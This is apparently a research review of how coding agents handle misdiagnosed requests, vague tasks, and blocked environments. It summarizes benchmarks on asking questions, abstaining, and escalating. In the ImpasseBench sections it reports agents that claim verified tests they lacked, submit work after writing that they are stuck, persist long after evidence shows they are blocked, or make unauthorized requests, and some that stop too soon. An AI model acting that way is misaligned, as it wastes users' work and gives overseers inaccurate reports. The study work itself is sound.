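A symlink is a small file that points to another file or folder. Microsoft's *Symlinks in Windows 10!* (2016) explains that Linux lets any user create one, while Windows traditionally required administrator rights. A program that creates symlinks can therefore work on its developer's Linux machine but crash for an ordinary Windows user.

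GPT-5.2 replied that the project could add the setting, and wrote a long plan for doing so. The plan was to change `cli_tools_click.py` and add an option to the command that starts the program. The option would have let the user pick another folder, but the program would still have tried to create a symlink there and crashed again.

The project's maintainer realized that the folder had nothing to do with the crash. The maintainer's solution was to copy the log file instead of linking to it. In simplified form, with invented variable names, the change is:

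```
-   os.symlink(log_file, latest_log)
+   shutil.copy2(log_file, latest_log)
```

The published illustration lists three checklist items: identifying the privilege problem, proposing a solution to it, and replacing the link with a copy. GPT-5.2's answer scored 0 out of 4, and the maintainer's scored 4 out of 4. The maintainer's perfect score isn't independent evidence, since the judge derived the checklist from that answer.

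### Wrong diagnosis or premature edit

GPT-5.2 was wrong because its answer relied on the user's incorrect theory that a different folder would help. Proposing an edit wasn't a mistake in itself, since the maintainer also answered with a code change, though a smaller one than GPT-5.2's.

A solution without any code change was available too. According to the Python documentation's *os* page, an ordinary Windows account can create symlinks once Developer Mode, a Windows setting, is on. Running the program as an administrator also works. Four possible answers show that the diagnosis and the decision to edit are separate matters:

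| Answer | Correct diagnosis? | Code change? | Stops the crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a setting for the log folder | No | Yes | No |
| Copy the log instead of linking to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn on Developer Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explain that the log folder is fixed | No | No | No |

In this example, whether the answer helps depends entirely on the diagnosis. But the checklist favours an edit, because the Developer Mode answer would lose the points for replacing the link with a copy. That answer could still suit a user who can't wait for a new release. And if the program keeps writing to the original log, the new lines won't appear in the copy.

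Programmers call this situation the XY problem. A user wants to achieve Y, believes that X is the way to do it, and asks only about X. *XYBench* (2026) tests models on 8,115 such questions, including one from a user who wants to hammer in a screw. Models scored 0.75 to 0.92 for addressing the request as stated, but only 0.33 to 0.71 for addressing the underlying goal. When choosing from a list of answers, they preferred the more helpful kind up to 84% of the time, but they often failed to write such answers themselves. *XYEval* (2026) finds that capable agents also follow users' bad advice when carrying out tasks. The hammer question involves no code, so a tendency to edit can't fully explain this behaviour.

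A premature edit may still have contributed to the symlink failure. GPT-5.2 might have started planning the new setting without ever looking for the cause of the crash. It named a specific file to change, so it had probably read some of the code, but its published answer doesn't show whether it opened the file that creates the symlink. Its trajectory would help to settle that. The edit can fairly be called premature if GPT-5.2 never opened the file. If it read the file and proposed the setting anyway, it deferred to the user or misunderstood the code.

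An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the question. One version would report WinError 1314 and ask why it happens, without suggesting a setting. If the model then found the privilege problem, the user's theory had probably misled it in the original version. Another version would keep the suggestion but tell the model to find the cause of the crash before proposing any code. An improvement would suggest that the model had originally proposed code too early, though the instruction might also lead it to question the user's theory.

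The distinction affects the choice of remedy. If code changes were forbidden, GPT-5.2 might give the last answer in the table instead, which is no more useful. Telling the model to check whether the requested change would solve the user's problem addresses the misdiagnosis directly and still allows the maintainer's edit.

Yang and colleagues' other example fits the term "edit bias" better. A user needs only a simple configuration change, but the model proposes a risky rewrite of the program's core logic. Even in this example, some change is needed, and the model's error is proposing one much larger than necessary.

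RepoProbe also provides less direct evidence for action bias than FixedBench, because its agents only describe changes in a written answer. The person who asked can ignore the advice, so a bad plan wastes their time but doesn't put unnecessary code into the product.

### What a model judge can establish

Gemini 3 Flash sorted the failures into categories that Yang and colleagues had drawn up after reading low-scoring answers. The shares for each model add up to about 100%, so each answer apparently received a single label. But the symlink answer fits at least two categories, because it concentrates on code edits at the expense of understanding and misinterprets the reason for the crash. If GPT-5.2 never opened the relevant file, the answer is also a context miss. The edit-bias share therefore depends partly on which label the judge assigns when several apply.

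The researchers read the answers labelled as edit bias to confirm the label. This check protects against false positives, but it can't find cases of edit bias that the judge put in another category. They describe no similar check of the other four categories. Their evidence is enough to show that edit bias occurs in all three models, but not to give a precise rate or to show that an urge to edit caused the failures.

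*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found that independent raters did not reproduce an inspector's decisions about which cases belonged to one failure category, which is a reason for caution about causes. The paper argues that researchers must test the reliability of causal labels separately, even if model judges are known to be good at choosing the better of two responses. It adds that comparisons between models depend on these individual labels, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro is one such comparison.

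Other researchers have tested their judges more thoroughly. For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), three people independently labelled the stage at which coding agents failed and agreed with the model judge in 87.5 to 100% of cases. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two human raters agreed on 29 of 30 failures, which the study attributes to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. Agreement was lower in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), where two panels of human annotators labelled 182 failed runs with an agreement score of 0.66.

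RepoProbe defines edit bias partly by whether an answer proposes a code change, which is easy to observe, and partly by whether the model put editing ahead of understanding, which is a matter of interpretation. Labels would probably be more reliable if they were based on two yes-or-no questions, whether the answer proposes a change and whether it identifies the correct cause.

Researchers would also have to ask both questions about the answers that scored 60% or more, which Gemini 3 Flash didn't sort. Many of those may also propose code changes, as the maintainer did. If answers that propose a change fail no more often than answers that don't, "edit bias" would be the wrong name for most of these failures.

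## Vague or unsuitable tasks: asking the user or declining the job

A report can describe a real bug but omit information an agent needs to fix it. The agent can then guess, ask the user or decline the job. SWE-bench gives no credit for asking or declining, so researchers had to change its tasks or collect new ones to study these responses.

### SWE-bench issues with the details removed

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, had the model GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The short versions keep the technical terms but lose most of the detail, including code snippets and error messages. The invented shop's issue might shrink to "Creating an invoice sometimes fails". The researchers ran six models in OpenHands under three conditions:

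- Full: the agent receives the original issue and can't ask questions.
- Hidden: the agent receives the short issue and can't ask questions.
- Interaction: the agent receives the short issue and must question a simulated user.

GPT-4o also simulates the user. It has the original issue and a list of the files that need changes, and if neither contains the answer, it replies that it doesn't have that information.

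Every model resolved significantly more issues with answers than without them, by up to 74% in relative terms. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolution rate on the original issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The prompt required the models to ask questions, so these results show how much answers help but not whether an agent would ask without being told to.

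In a later experiment, *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) used separate models to ask questions and write code. One model wrote questions about 250 shortened issues before a second model, which was the same in every run, began to code. The researchers also trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions.

| Source of the questions | Questions per issue | Issues resolved |
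|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None, but with the complete issue | 0 | 41.6% |

Without the missing details, the coding agent scored 19.2 points lower, and GPT-5's questions recovered 13.2 of those points. The gains would probably be smaller with real users, because a simulated user replies at once and remembers everything in the report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that naturally vague reports tend to contain more snippets and error messages than artificially vague ones, which leaves less for a question to recover.

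### How often agents ask, and about what

The models in *Ambig-SWE* almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention them. Each agent then received either the original or the short issue, along with a prompt that allowed questions. The neutral version permitted them if anything was unclear, and the strong version described them as critical to success. An ideal agent would ask about every short issue and none of the originals.

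| Model | Neutral: asked about short issues | Neutral: asked about originals | Strong: asked about short issues | Strong: asked about originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |

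Only Sonnet 4 came close to the ideal. Encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek-V2 ask less, so a prompt that works with one model can fail with another. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for ten steps and then asked a good question would count as one that never asked.

Assigning the search for missing information and the coding to separate agents may help. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried this in *Ask or Assume?*, with both agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands. The pair resolved 69.4% of underspecified SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The two agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

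Some gaps in a task become apparent only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks with such gaps. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of larger codebases in several programming languages, and half ask for database queries. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task. For example, a requirement might call for a fallback value without giving it, or two requirements might contradict each other. These gaps are in the user's instructions, whereas the tool that Chen and colleagues gave agents for escalating to a person was meant for broken environments.

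The agent has a tool for asking a simulated human. If a question targets one of the gaps, the tool returns the missing fact, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a gap. The benchmark combines them into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

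An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%. In the software task results below, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
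| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in pass rates exaggerates how bad the agents are at asking questions. An agent passes only if it resolves every gap, and the average task has 3.8 of them. An agent that resolved each gap with 80% probability, independently of the others, would resolve them all in about 43% of attempts. The researchers also discarded tasks that models could often pass without asking, so lucky guesses raise the pass rates very little. Recall is a fairer measure, but it is still poor, since the best agent left almost two thirds of the gaps in the software tasks unresolved.

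Agents don't always ask the user a question when they notice a gap in the task. A model judge sorted the failed runs by type, and in 45% of Claude's "alignment" failures, the agent wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Sonnet 4.6 behaved similarly on stale bug reports, acknowledging the existing fix but still editing the code.

The best time to ask depends on the question. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description. But *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that answers about the user's goal lose nearly all their value once an agent is 10% of the way through a long task. Answers about missing inputs stay useful until about halfway, and asking anything after that point left agents worse off than not asking. The study's tasks were general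 workflows, not only code repairs, but in most repairs an agent could act on both findings by reading the relevant code and asking before its first edit.

### When a question pays

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's agent has found the cause of the invoice crash but doesn't know which fix the owner wants. It estimates a 70% chance that invoices should print with a blank postcode, and a 30% chance that the program should refuse to print them until someone enters one. The owner would need 60 minutes to discover and correct a wrong guess, while a question would interrupt them for 10 minutes.

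| Action | Expected cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| Assume a blank postcode | 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes |
| Ask, if the owner certainly knows the answer | 10 minutes |
| Ask, if the owner has a 40% chance of knowing, then guess if necessary | 10 + 0.6 × 18 = 20.8 minutes |
| Read more code, become 95% sure, then guess | 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes |

Let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *W* the cost of a wrong guess, *A* the cost of asking and *q* the chance that the user can answer. A question is cheaper than an immediate guess if

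*q* × (1 − *p*) × *W* > *A*.

If the owner certainly knows the answer, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong exceeds one in six. If nobody reviews its changes and a mistake wastes 600 minutes, it should ask whenever that chance exceeds about 2%. In this example, reading more of the code is better than asking or guessing right away, provided that the code contains the answer.

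The rule depends on the agent estimating *p* accurately. An overconfident agent that is 95% sure of its guess about the blank postcode expects to lose 3 minutes by guessing, so it doesn't ask, although the true expected loss is 18 minutes. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a simpler version of the rule, in which the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for *W*, so the agent would use the same threshold for choosing a button's colour as for deleting customer records unless someone adjusted it for each kind of task.

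### The case against asking more

Many questions would not affect whether the agent fixes the bug. In *Asking What Matters*, the coding agent resolved 22.4% of the shortened issues without any answers, more than half of the 41.6% it resolved with complete information. Asking about every vague issue would therefore interrupt many users whose bug the agent could have fixed anyway, as well as users whose bug it can't fix even with all the details.

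Users often don't know the answer to a model's question. Only about 37% of GPT-5's questions asked for information in the complete issue. One question, about stray spaces in a PDF, required the user to distinguish explicit spaces from those that the typesetting program inserts. The complete issue is an imperfect substitute for a real user, who may know more than they wrote down, but if users could answer only 37% of questions, asking the question in the illustration would be worse than guessing.

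Other questions can be answered by reading the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder and DeepSeek-V2 asked questions immediately, including some about details they could have looked up. The Claude Sonnet models explored the codebase first, then asked about what was still unclear. Qwen asked 6.02 questions per issue, compared with 4.03 for Sonnet 4, but obtained only slightly more information by the researchers' measure. In some runs, Qwen asked which files to change, received the answer, and then searched for those files anyway.

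Getting answers didn't shorten the work either. Sonnet 4 took 75 steps on average when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, even though without answers it explored the codebase extensively and tried several solutions to make up for the missing details. Some users also hand over a job because they don't want to discuss it. OpenAI's advice to implement with reasonable assumptions suits them, as long as a wrong assumption is easy to reverse. We can't tell from the benchmarks how many such users there are, because the simulated users never get annoyed or take until the next morning to reply.

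These objections support asking fewer, better questions rather than none. An agent can also state its assumption in the final message, so that the user reads one more sentence instead of being interrupted. This works for the blank postcode, but not for a change that is in use before anyone reads the message.

### Training models to ask selectively

CLARITI began as Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig first trained it on 3,000 examples of vague issues with suitable questions, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that averages four scores:

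- Non-redundancy: the issue doesn't already answer the question.
- Diversity: the question isn't a template that would fit any issue.
- Answerability: the complete issue contains the answer.
- Relevance: the question concerns a kind of information associated with successful repairs.

The researchers set the relevance weights by running a coding agent on 700 issues with different details removed. Error information, such as the message or the list of calls that led to a crash, was most strongly associated with success, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Such information was the subject of 26.4% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. On one issue from the plotting library Matplotlib, all of GPT-5's questions were unanswerable, while none of CLARITI's were.

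CLARITI's advantage over GPT-5 is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It also resolved three more of the 250 issues, but that difference could easily be chance. The reason for its success is less certain. When the researchers removed the answerability score from training, the resolution rate fell to 24.4%, and they concluded that unanswerable questions actively do harm. But that rate is slightly above the 22.4% achieved with no questions, and GPT-5 nano reached 29.6% with almost the same answerability score.

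Trinh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions while it works. The model gains 0.3 for each question that finds a gap in the task and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also receives a reward equal to the share of gaps it found. Without that final reward, asking raises the expected total whenever the chance of finding a gap exceeds 25%. In a task with four gaps, the final reward lowers that threshold to about 15%. This scheme puts little weight on interrupting the user, so a team with busier users would need a larger penalty.

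Training improved precision, recall and the pass rate on new tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions in software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. Their tests don't establish this, since they used only 30 new tasks in each field and every task had at least three gaps. A model could improve partly by learning that something is always missing. Including complete tasks would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

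Coding models may not need training to ask questions selectively. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a method that generates many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With at most five questions per task, the method balanced precision and recall better than prompting the agent to ask. This was true for each of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5.

### Declining bugs and discarding patches

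Asking the user questions doesn't help when the task is beyond the agent's ability. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a repair agent at Google so that developers would spend less time reviewing bad patches.

The abstention policy decides whether to attempt a bug before the repair agent starts. Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the bug's title and description, but no code, and predicts "success" or "failure". The system declines the bug if the model gives the word "success" a probability below 0.5. The prompt lists five signs of a promising bug, such as a clear problem, a precise location in the code and a simple, localized fix.

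The validation policy first rejects finished patches that break the build or existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the bug report and the original contents of the files the agent edited to write a specification of a correct fix. In a second call, the model compares the patch with that specification and produces a confidence score. The strictest setting keeps only patches at or above the 90th percentile of these scores.

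The researchers tested both policies on 174 bugs that people had reported and later fixed, with 20 repair attempts per bug. A patch succeeded if it passed a hidden test for the bug. The last column below estimates how many good fixes developers would receive if they saw one patch for each remaining bug.

| Filters | Bugs remaining | Chance that a patch succeeds | Good fixes expected |
|---|---|---|---|
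| None | 174 | 11.3% | 20 |
| Abstention | 38 | 21.1% | 8 |
| Abstention and yes-or-no validation | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention and 75th percentile | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstention and 90th percentile | 12 | 53% | 6 |

Validation can raise the number of good fixes because it picks from 20 attempts at each bug. (The paper's diagram shows 39 bugs after abstention, but its percentages imply 38.)

The agent fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but abstention discarded 30 of these. With one attempt per bug, abstention loses about 12 good fixes and avoids about 124 failures, which is worthwhile if reviewing a failed patch takes more than about a tenth of the time that a good fix saves. Validation also loses good fixes. Given a single correct patch, it would show that patch to a developer 54% of the time at the yes-or-no setting and only 16% at the strictest.

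The filters worked less consistently on machine-reported bugs. For 198 crashes caused by missing values, the same general kind as the shop's crash, strict validation raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%. For 50 bugs that came with a reproduction test, a set of four patches that passed the test included at least one acceptable patch 74% of the time, and filtering by the model did not improve on that.

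Both policies favour local repairs. The abstention prompt favours bugs with a simple fix in a known place, so part of the higher success rate comes from removing bugs where locality bias would do the most damage. The validation model writes its specification from the files the agent chose, so it may miss that the right change belongs in another file. In one case, the requested change was to show numbers without a decimal point when users gave up points. The agent changed one constant, which removed the decimal point everywhere, and the validator accepted the patch. The human developer had made the format a setting and changed only the calls that needed it.

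The abstention policy can't replace the abstain-or-fix prompt for stale reports, because it is based on the assumption that every bug needs a code change and doesn't check the code. It also has no way to request missing information. The reports it declined were shorter on average, at 772 characters against 1,239, and named fewer pieces of code. Some of those bugs were probably too hard for the agent, but others may only have lacked an error message that the reporter could have supplied.

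## Blocked tasks: continuing when only outside help can restore progress

Some tasks are blocked by problems that clarifying the requirements can't fix. For example, an agent can have a clear report of a real bug and be able to write the repair, but the disk is full or it lacks permission to change the file. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ImpasseBench to study what coding agents do when blocked like this. They use "over-persistence" to mean continuing to work after the agent's own evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress, and "evidence-action gap" for the wider mismatch between what an agent has seen and what it does next.

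### Twelve faults added to solvable tasks

The researchers took 102 repair tasks in ten Python projects from SWE-smith, a benchmark built from real repositories. They chose equal numbers of tasks with small, medium and large reference patches. Agents worked on every task in a healthy environment and again with each fault that could apply to it.

| Group | Injected faults | Right response |
|---|---|---|
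| Persistent barriers | Read-only filesystem, no space to write, unreadable source files, source files the agent can't change, missing dependency, early loss of the sandbox | Try reasonable recovery steps, then report the help needed |
| Verification limits | Unreadable tests, damaged Python environment, loss of the sandbox after an edit | Keep the useful edits and say what remains untested |
| Temporary faults | One failed call to the version-control program Git, two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again and carry on |
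| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check the behaviour and report the mismatch |

The sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. No fixed policy works for every task, because an agent that always gives up at the first error fails the tasks with temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails those with persistent barriers.

Each agent could run commands, edit files and end the run with a completion tool. The tool had one field for whether the tests passed and another for explaining why they could not, so an agent could end honestly without a verified repair. A run could last up to 80 steps. In healthy environments and under temporary faults, 98.5% of runs finished within that limit, so it seldom cut off ordinary work.

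Chen and colleagues tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, two versions of Qwen3-Coder (30B and 480B), two of Gemini (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Sol). They ran each combination of model, task and fault once with these basic tools and once with an added tool for escalating to a human. The experiment produced 19,371 trajectories.

### Marking the step at which the evidence suffices

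The researchers wrote a "blocker card" for each fault, listing the evidence an agent needs before it can reasonably conclude that it is blocked. A program compares every tool call and its output with the card, which the agent never sees. The researchers chose this method over a fixed deadline, which would be unfair because agents run into the fault at different times.

Suppose the invented shop's source folder belongs to root, the administrator account, and the agent runs as an ordinary user. The evaluator would mark the trajectory like this:

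| Step | Action | Output | Evaluator's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Edit `customers.py` | Permission denied | First contact with the fault |
| 5 | List the owner of the folder | root | Evidence sufficient |
| 6 | Try the same edit again | Permission denied | First call after sufficient evidence |

The denied edit alone isn't enough, since the agent might be able to change the file's permissions itself. The card also requires either a look at who owns the file or a refused attempt to change its permissions. In simplified notation, the evidence is sufficient at step *t* if

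*s*(*t*) = **1**[*ℓ*(*t*) ≥ *k*] × *d*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) = 1.

Here *ℓ*(*t*) is the longest streak of failed calls so far that match the fault, and *k* is the number of failures the card requires. The term *d*(*t*) becomes 1 once an output shows the cause. For a missing dependency, *r*(*t*) becomes 1 only after an attempt to install the package has failed, and for the other faults it is always 1. Step *t\** is the first with *s*(*t*) = 1, and the evaluator counts the agent's calls after it.

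For loss of the sandbox, *k* is 3 because the temporary version of that fault lasts two calls. An agent can't know this, so a fourth or fifth attempt isn't obviously unreasonable. The mark also records only what the tools returned, so it doesn't show that the model understood the output or that a repair was impossible.

In one real run, the source folder of sqlparse, a library for processing database queries, was locked. Gemini 3.5 Flash met the fault at step 12 and had sufficient evidence at step 13, but made 67 more tool calls and reached the limit. (The paper's opening illustration puts this point at step 5, but its table of recorded cases gives step 13.) In a second run of the same task, with the escalation tool, Flash had sufficient evidence at step 12 and asked for help at step 43.

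### How long agents continued

Under the persistent barriers, agents with only the basic tools collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of 4,344 runs. In 4,271 cases, the agent had sufficient evidence both with and without the escalation tool. In the basic-tool runs of those cases, agents reached that point at step 7.5 and then made 38.9 further tool calls, on average. Only 20.3% ended the run within ten steps, and 34.0% continued to the limit, compared with 33.5% of all 4,344 runs.

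The averages combine models that behave very differently. The table also includes results with the escalation tool. A ticket is the report an agent files when it escalates.

| Model | Calls after sufficient evidence, basic tools | Change with escalation tool | Reached limit, basic tools | Reached limit, escalation tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.1 | −6.8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
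| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10.5 | −8.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2 | −42.4 | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5 | −30.4 | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | −30.4 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9 | −45.0 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 21.9 | −4.2 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 14.6 | −0.9 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Repair ability doesn't explain why some models reached the limit more often than others. Qwen3-Coder 30B had the lowest bug repair rate in a healthy environment, 43.1%, but almost never reached the limit. Haiku repaired 59.8% and reached the limit in nine runs out of ten.

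Kimi and Haiku also persisted in different ways. After the early loss of the sandbox, each averaged more than 70 more calls, but 79.3% of Kimi's calls were exact repeats of earlier ones, compared with 5.9% of Haiku's. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* inserts a reminder after five identical calls in a row. That might interrupt Kimi, but it usually wouldn't trigger for an agent like Haiku that keeps varying its calls.

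The missing dependency may not belong in the persistent group, because an agent can often write a correct patch without the package. In a later experiment on SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 46 of the 90 missing-dependency tasks with known results and never escalated. Its success rate was almost the same in a healthy environment. Continuing was therefore the right decision in many of these runs. The fault affects only 264 of the 4,344 runs in the main experiment, so excluding it would barely change the overall averages.

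### What the escalation tool changed

The added tool ends the run and files a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence, the attempts at recovery, the help the agent needs and the condition for resuming work. The tool came with instructions to use it for lasting infrastructure problems that agents could not resolve themselves.

With the tool, agents made an average of 17.5 calls after reaching sufficient evidence, down from 38.9. The share of runs that reached the limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share that ended within ten steps rose from 20.3% to 45.7%. Agents still reached sufficient evidence at step 7.5 on average, so the tool changed only what they did afterward. Every detected unauthorized request under these barriers came after the evidence was sufficient, and the tool reduced the share of runs containing one from 3.89% to 0.68%.

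The gains were largest for the locked source folder, where the share of appropriate endings rose from 17.9% to 72.9%. An ending was appropriate if the agent escalated, or if it completed the task and admitted that verification was incomplete. For the missing dependency, the rate fell from 43.9% to 39.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and agents filed only two tickets. Most of the runs that lost credit did so because the agent now claimed to have verified its work. In nine of those runs, Terra had tested the code in isolation or with a substitute for the package, and it disclosed the limitation in eight of them. All nine counted as worse endings under the scoring rule, although some may have been good engineering.

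Making it easier to stop also caused some agents to stop too soon. Under the temporary sandbox fault, ten of 816 runs ended in escalation with an empty patch, although the sandbox would have worked again after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were Terra's and one was Kimi's, and all ten began with a failure in the editing tool. The same two models continued in 14 other runs that began the same way. All 14 produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests.

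Terra's success on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, a loss of 13 repairs. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to these handoffs, but five of the lost repairs came under the Git fault, where Terra never escalated. Premature handoffs can therefore explain at most eight, and some of those may be due to chance. Across all eight models, the tool had no clear effect on repairs under temporary faults.

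### Whether the tickets were useful

Whoever receives a ticket needs to know what the agent has already done as well as what went wrong. For the shop, the agent would need to report that it can't write to the source folder, has found the cause in `customers.py`, has saved no changes and run no tests, and needs write permission to continue.

GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets from the persistent barriers, without being told which model had written each one. It judged 74.1% sufficient for someone to act on and the other 25.9% partly sufficient. Nearly all tickets fully described the obstacle, the requested help and the condition for resuming. However, 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including 97.3% of those rated partly sufficient.

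Models that filed tickets more often did not necessarily write better ones. Kimi filed a ticket in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed one in 19.7% of runs, and 86.9% of those were sufficient. Terra rated its own tickets highest, at 92.1%, followed by Sol's at 87.4%. A model can favour its own style even when the author's name is hidden, and the researchers did not measure agreement with human readers. The rating also covers only the information in the ticket, so a clear ticket that falsely claimed a completed edit could still score well.

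A form with separate fields for saved changes, unfinished work and tests run would address the most common omission. Chen and colleagues recommend prompting for this information but did not test such a form.

### A monitor that puts the evidence together

Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom used the escalation tool. It usually ended the run as complete but unverified, which was honest, but it didn't ask anyone to remove the obstacle. Chen and colleagues therefore added a rule-based monitor to its harness. The monitor reads the agent's actions and their outputs but cannot access the blocker card. If it finds a denied edit, evidence that root owns the file and a refused permission change, all concerning the same file, it adds a message that lists these observations, asks the agent to consider what work remains possible, and provides a ticket template with the errors and attempts filled in. The agent still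 decides whether to continue, escalate or finish.

The researchers designed the monitor on SWE-smith tasks and tested it on 102 other tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Both groups of runs had the escalation tool. If the agent escalated, a script removed the fault once and the agent resumed with the rest of its 80 steps, so the researchers could measure whether asking for help led to a repair. The table gives the number of runs, out of 102 for each fault.

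| Fault | Escalated, no reminders | Escalated, with reminders | Solved, no reminders | Solved, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source files can't be changed | 4 | 79 | 2 | 43 |
| Source files can't be read | 12 | 51 | 4 | 26 |
| Read-only filesystem | 2 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| No space to write | 3 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Early loss of the sandbox | 62 | 59 | 32 | 26 |
| Total of 510 runs | 83 | 217 | 39 | 111 |

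The total success rate rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Of the 72 additional repairs, 63 came from the two faults involving access to source files. The monitor issues no reminders when the sandbox is lost, because repeated connection errors don't show whether the loss is permanent. The small decline in that row is therefore due to chance.

In both groups, the agent solved tasks only after it had escalated and the script had removed the fault. When it escalated, it solved 47% of tasks without reminders and 51% with them, close to its 50.3% success rate in a healthy environment. The monitor therefore raised the total by making the agent escalate more often. A real operator would take longer than the script and might misunderstand the ticket, so the benefit outside the experiment would probably be smaller.

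Chen and colleagues also claim that the monitor doesn't disturb ordinary work. It issued no reminders on 149 healthy tasks, so its false alarm rate on similar tasks is probably below about 2%. Their comparison of success rates, 50.3% with reminders disabled and 49.0% with them enabled, is weaker evidence. It failed the standard they had set in advance, which required no drop and a statistical lower bound above −3 points, because success fell and the bound was −10.7. Since no reminders were issued, both groups received the same treatment, and the difference between them was chance.

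The monitor was tested on new tasks with familiar types of fault. A rule written for denied edits won't detect an expired password or a broken network connection, which need their own rules. An extension that automatically retried failed operations did not significantly improve task success, partly because the agent had already recovered from every temporary sandbox fault without it.

### When the reported bug was already absent

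The task-mismatch condition resembles a stale report in FixedBench, except that the model must submit an empty patch and also explain the mismatch. When the escalation tool is available, filing a ticket also counts as correct. The tool raised the rate of correct responses only from 10.7% to 11.5% (95% confidence interval for the change, −1.6 to +3.1 points).

These results are from the condition with the basic tools, where the evidence is sufficient if the agent successfully ran something related to the issue before its first edit. Passing unrelated tests doesn't count.

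| Model | Collected sufficient evidence | Responded correctly | Stopped by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69.6% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.1% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.8% | 9.2% | 29.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.1% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.1% | 15.7% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 82.4% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 78.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

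Across the eight models, agents collected the evidence in about 84% of runs but responded correctly in about 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran until the harness stopped it more often when there was nothing to repair (54.9% of runs) than when a persistent barrier blocked progress (40.5%).

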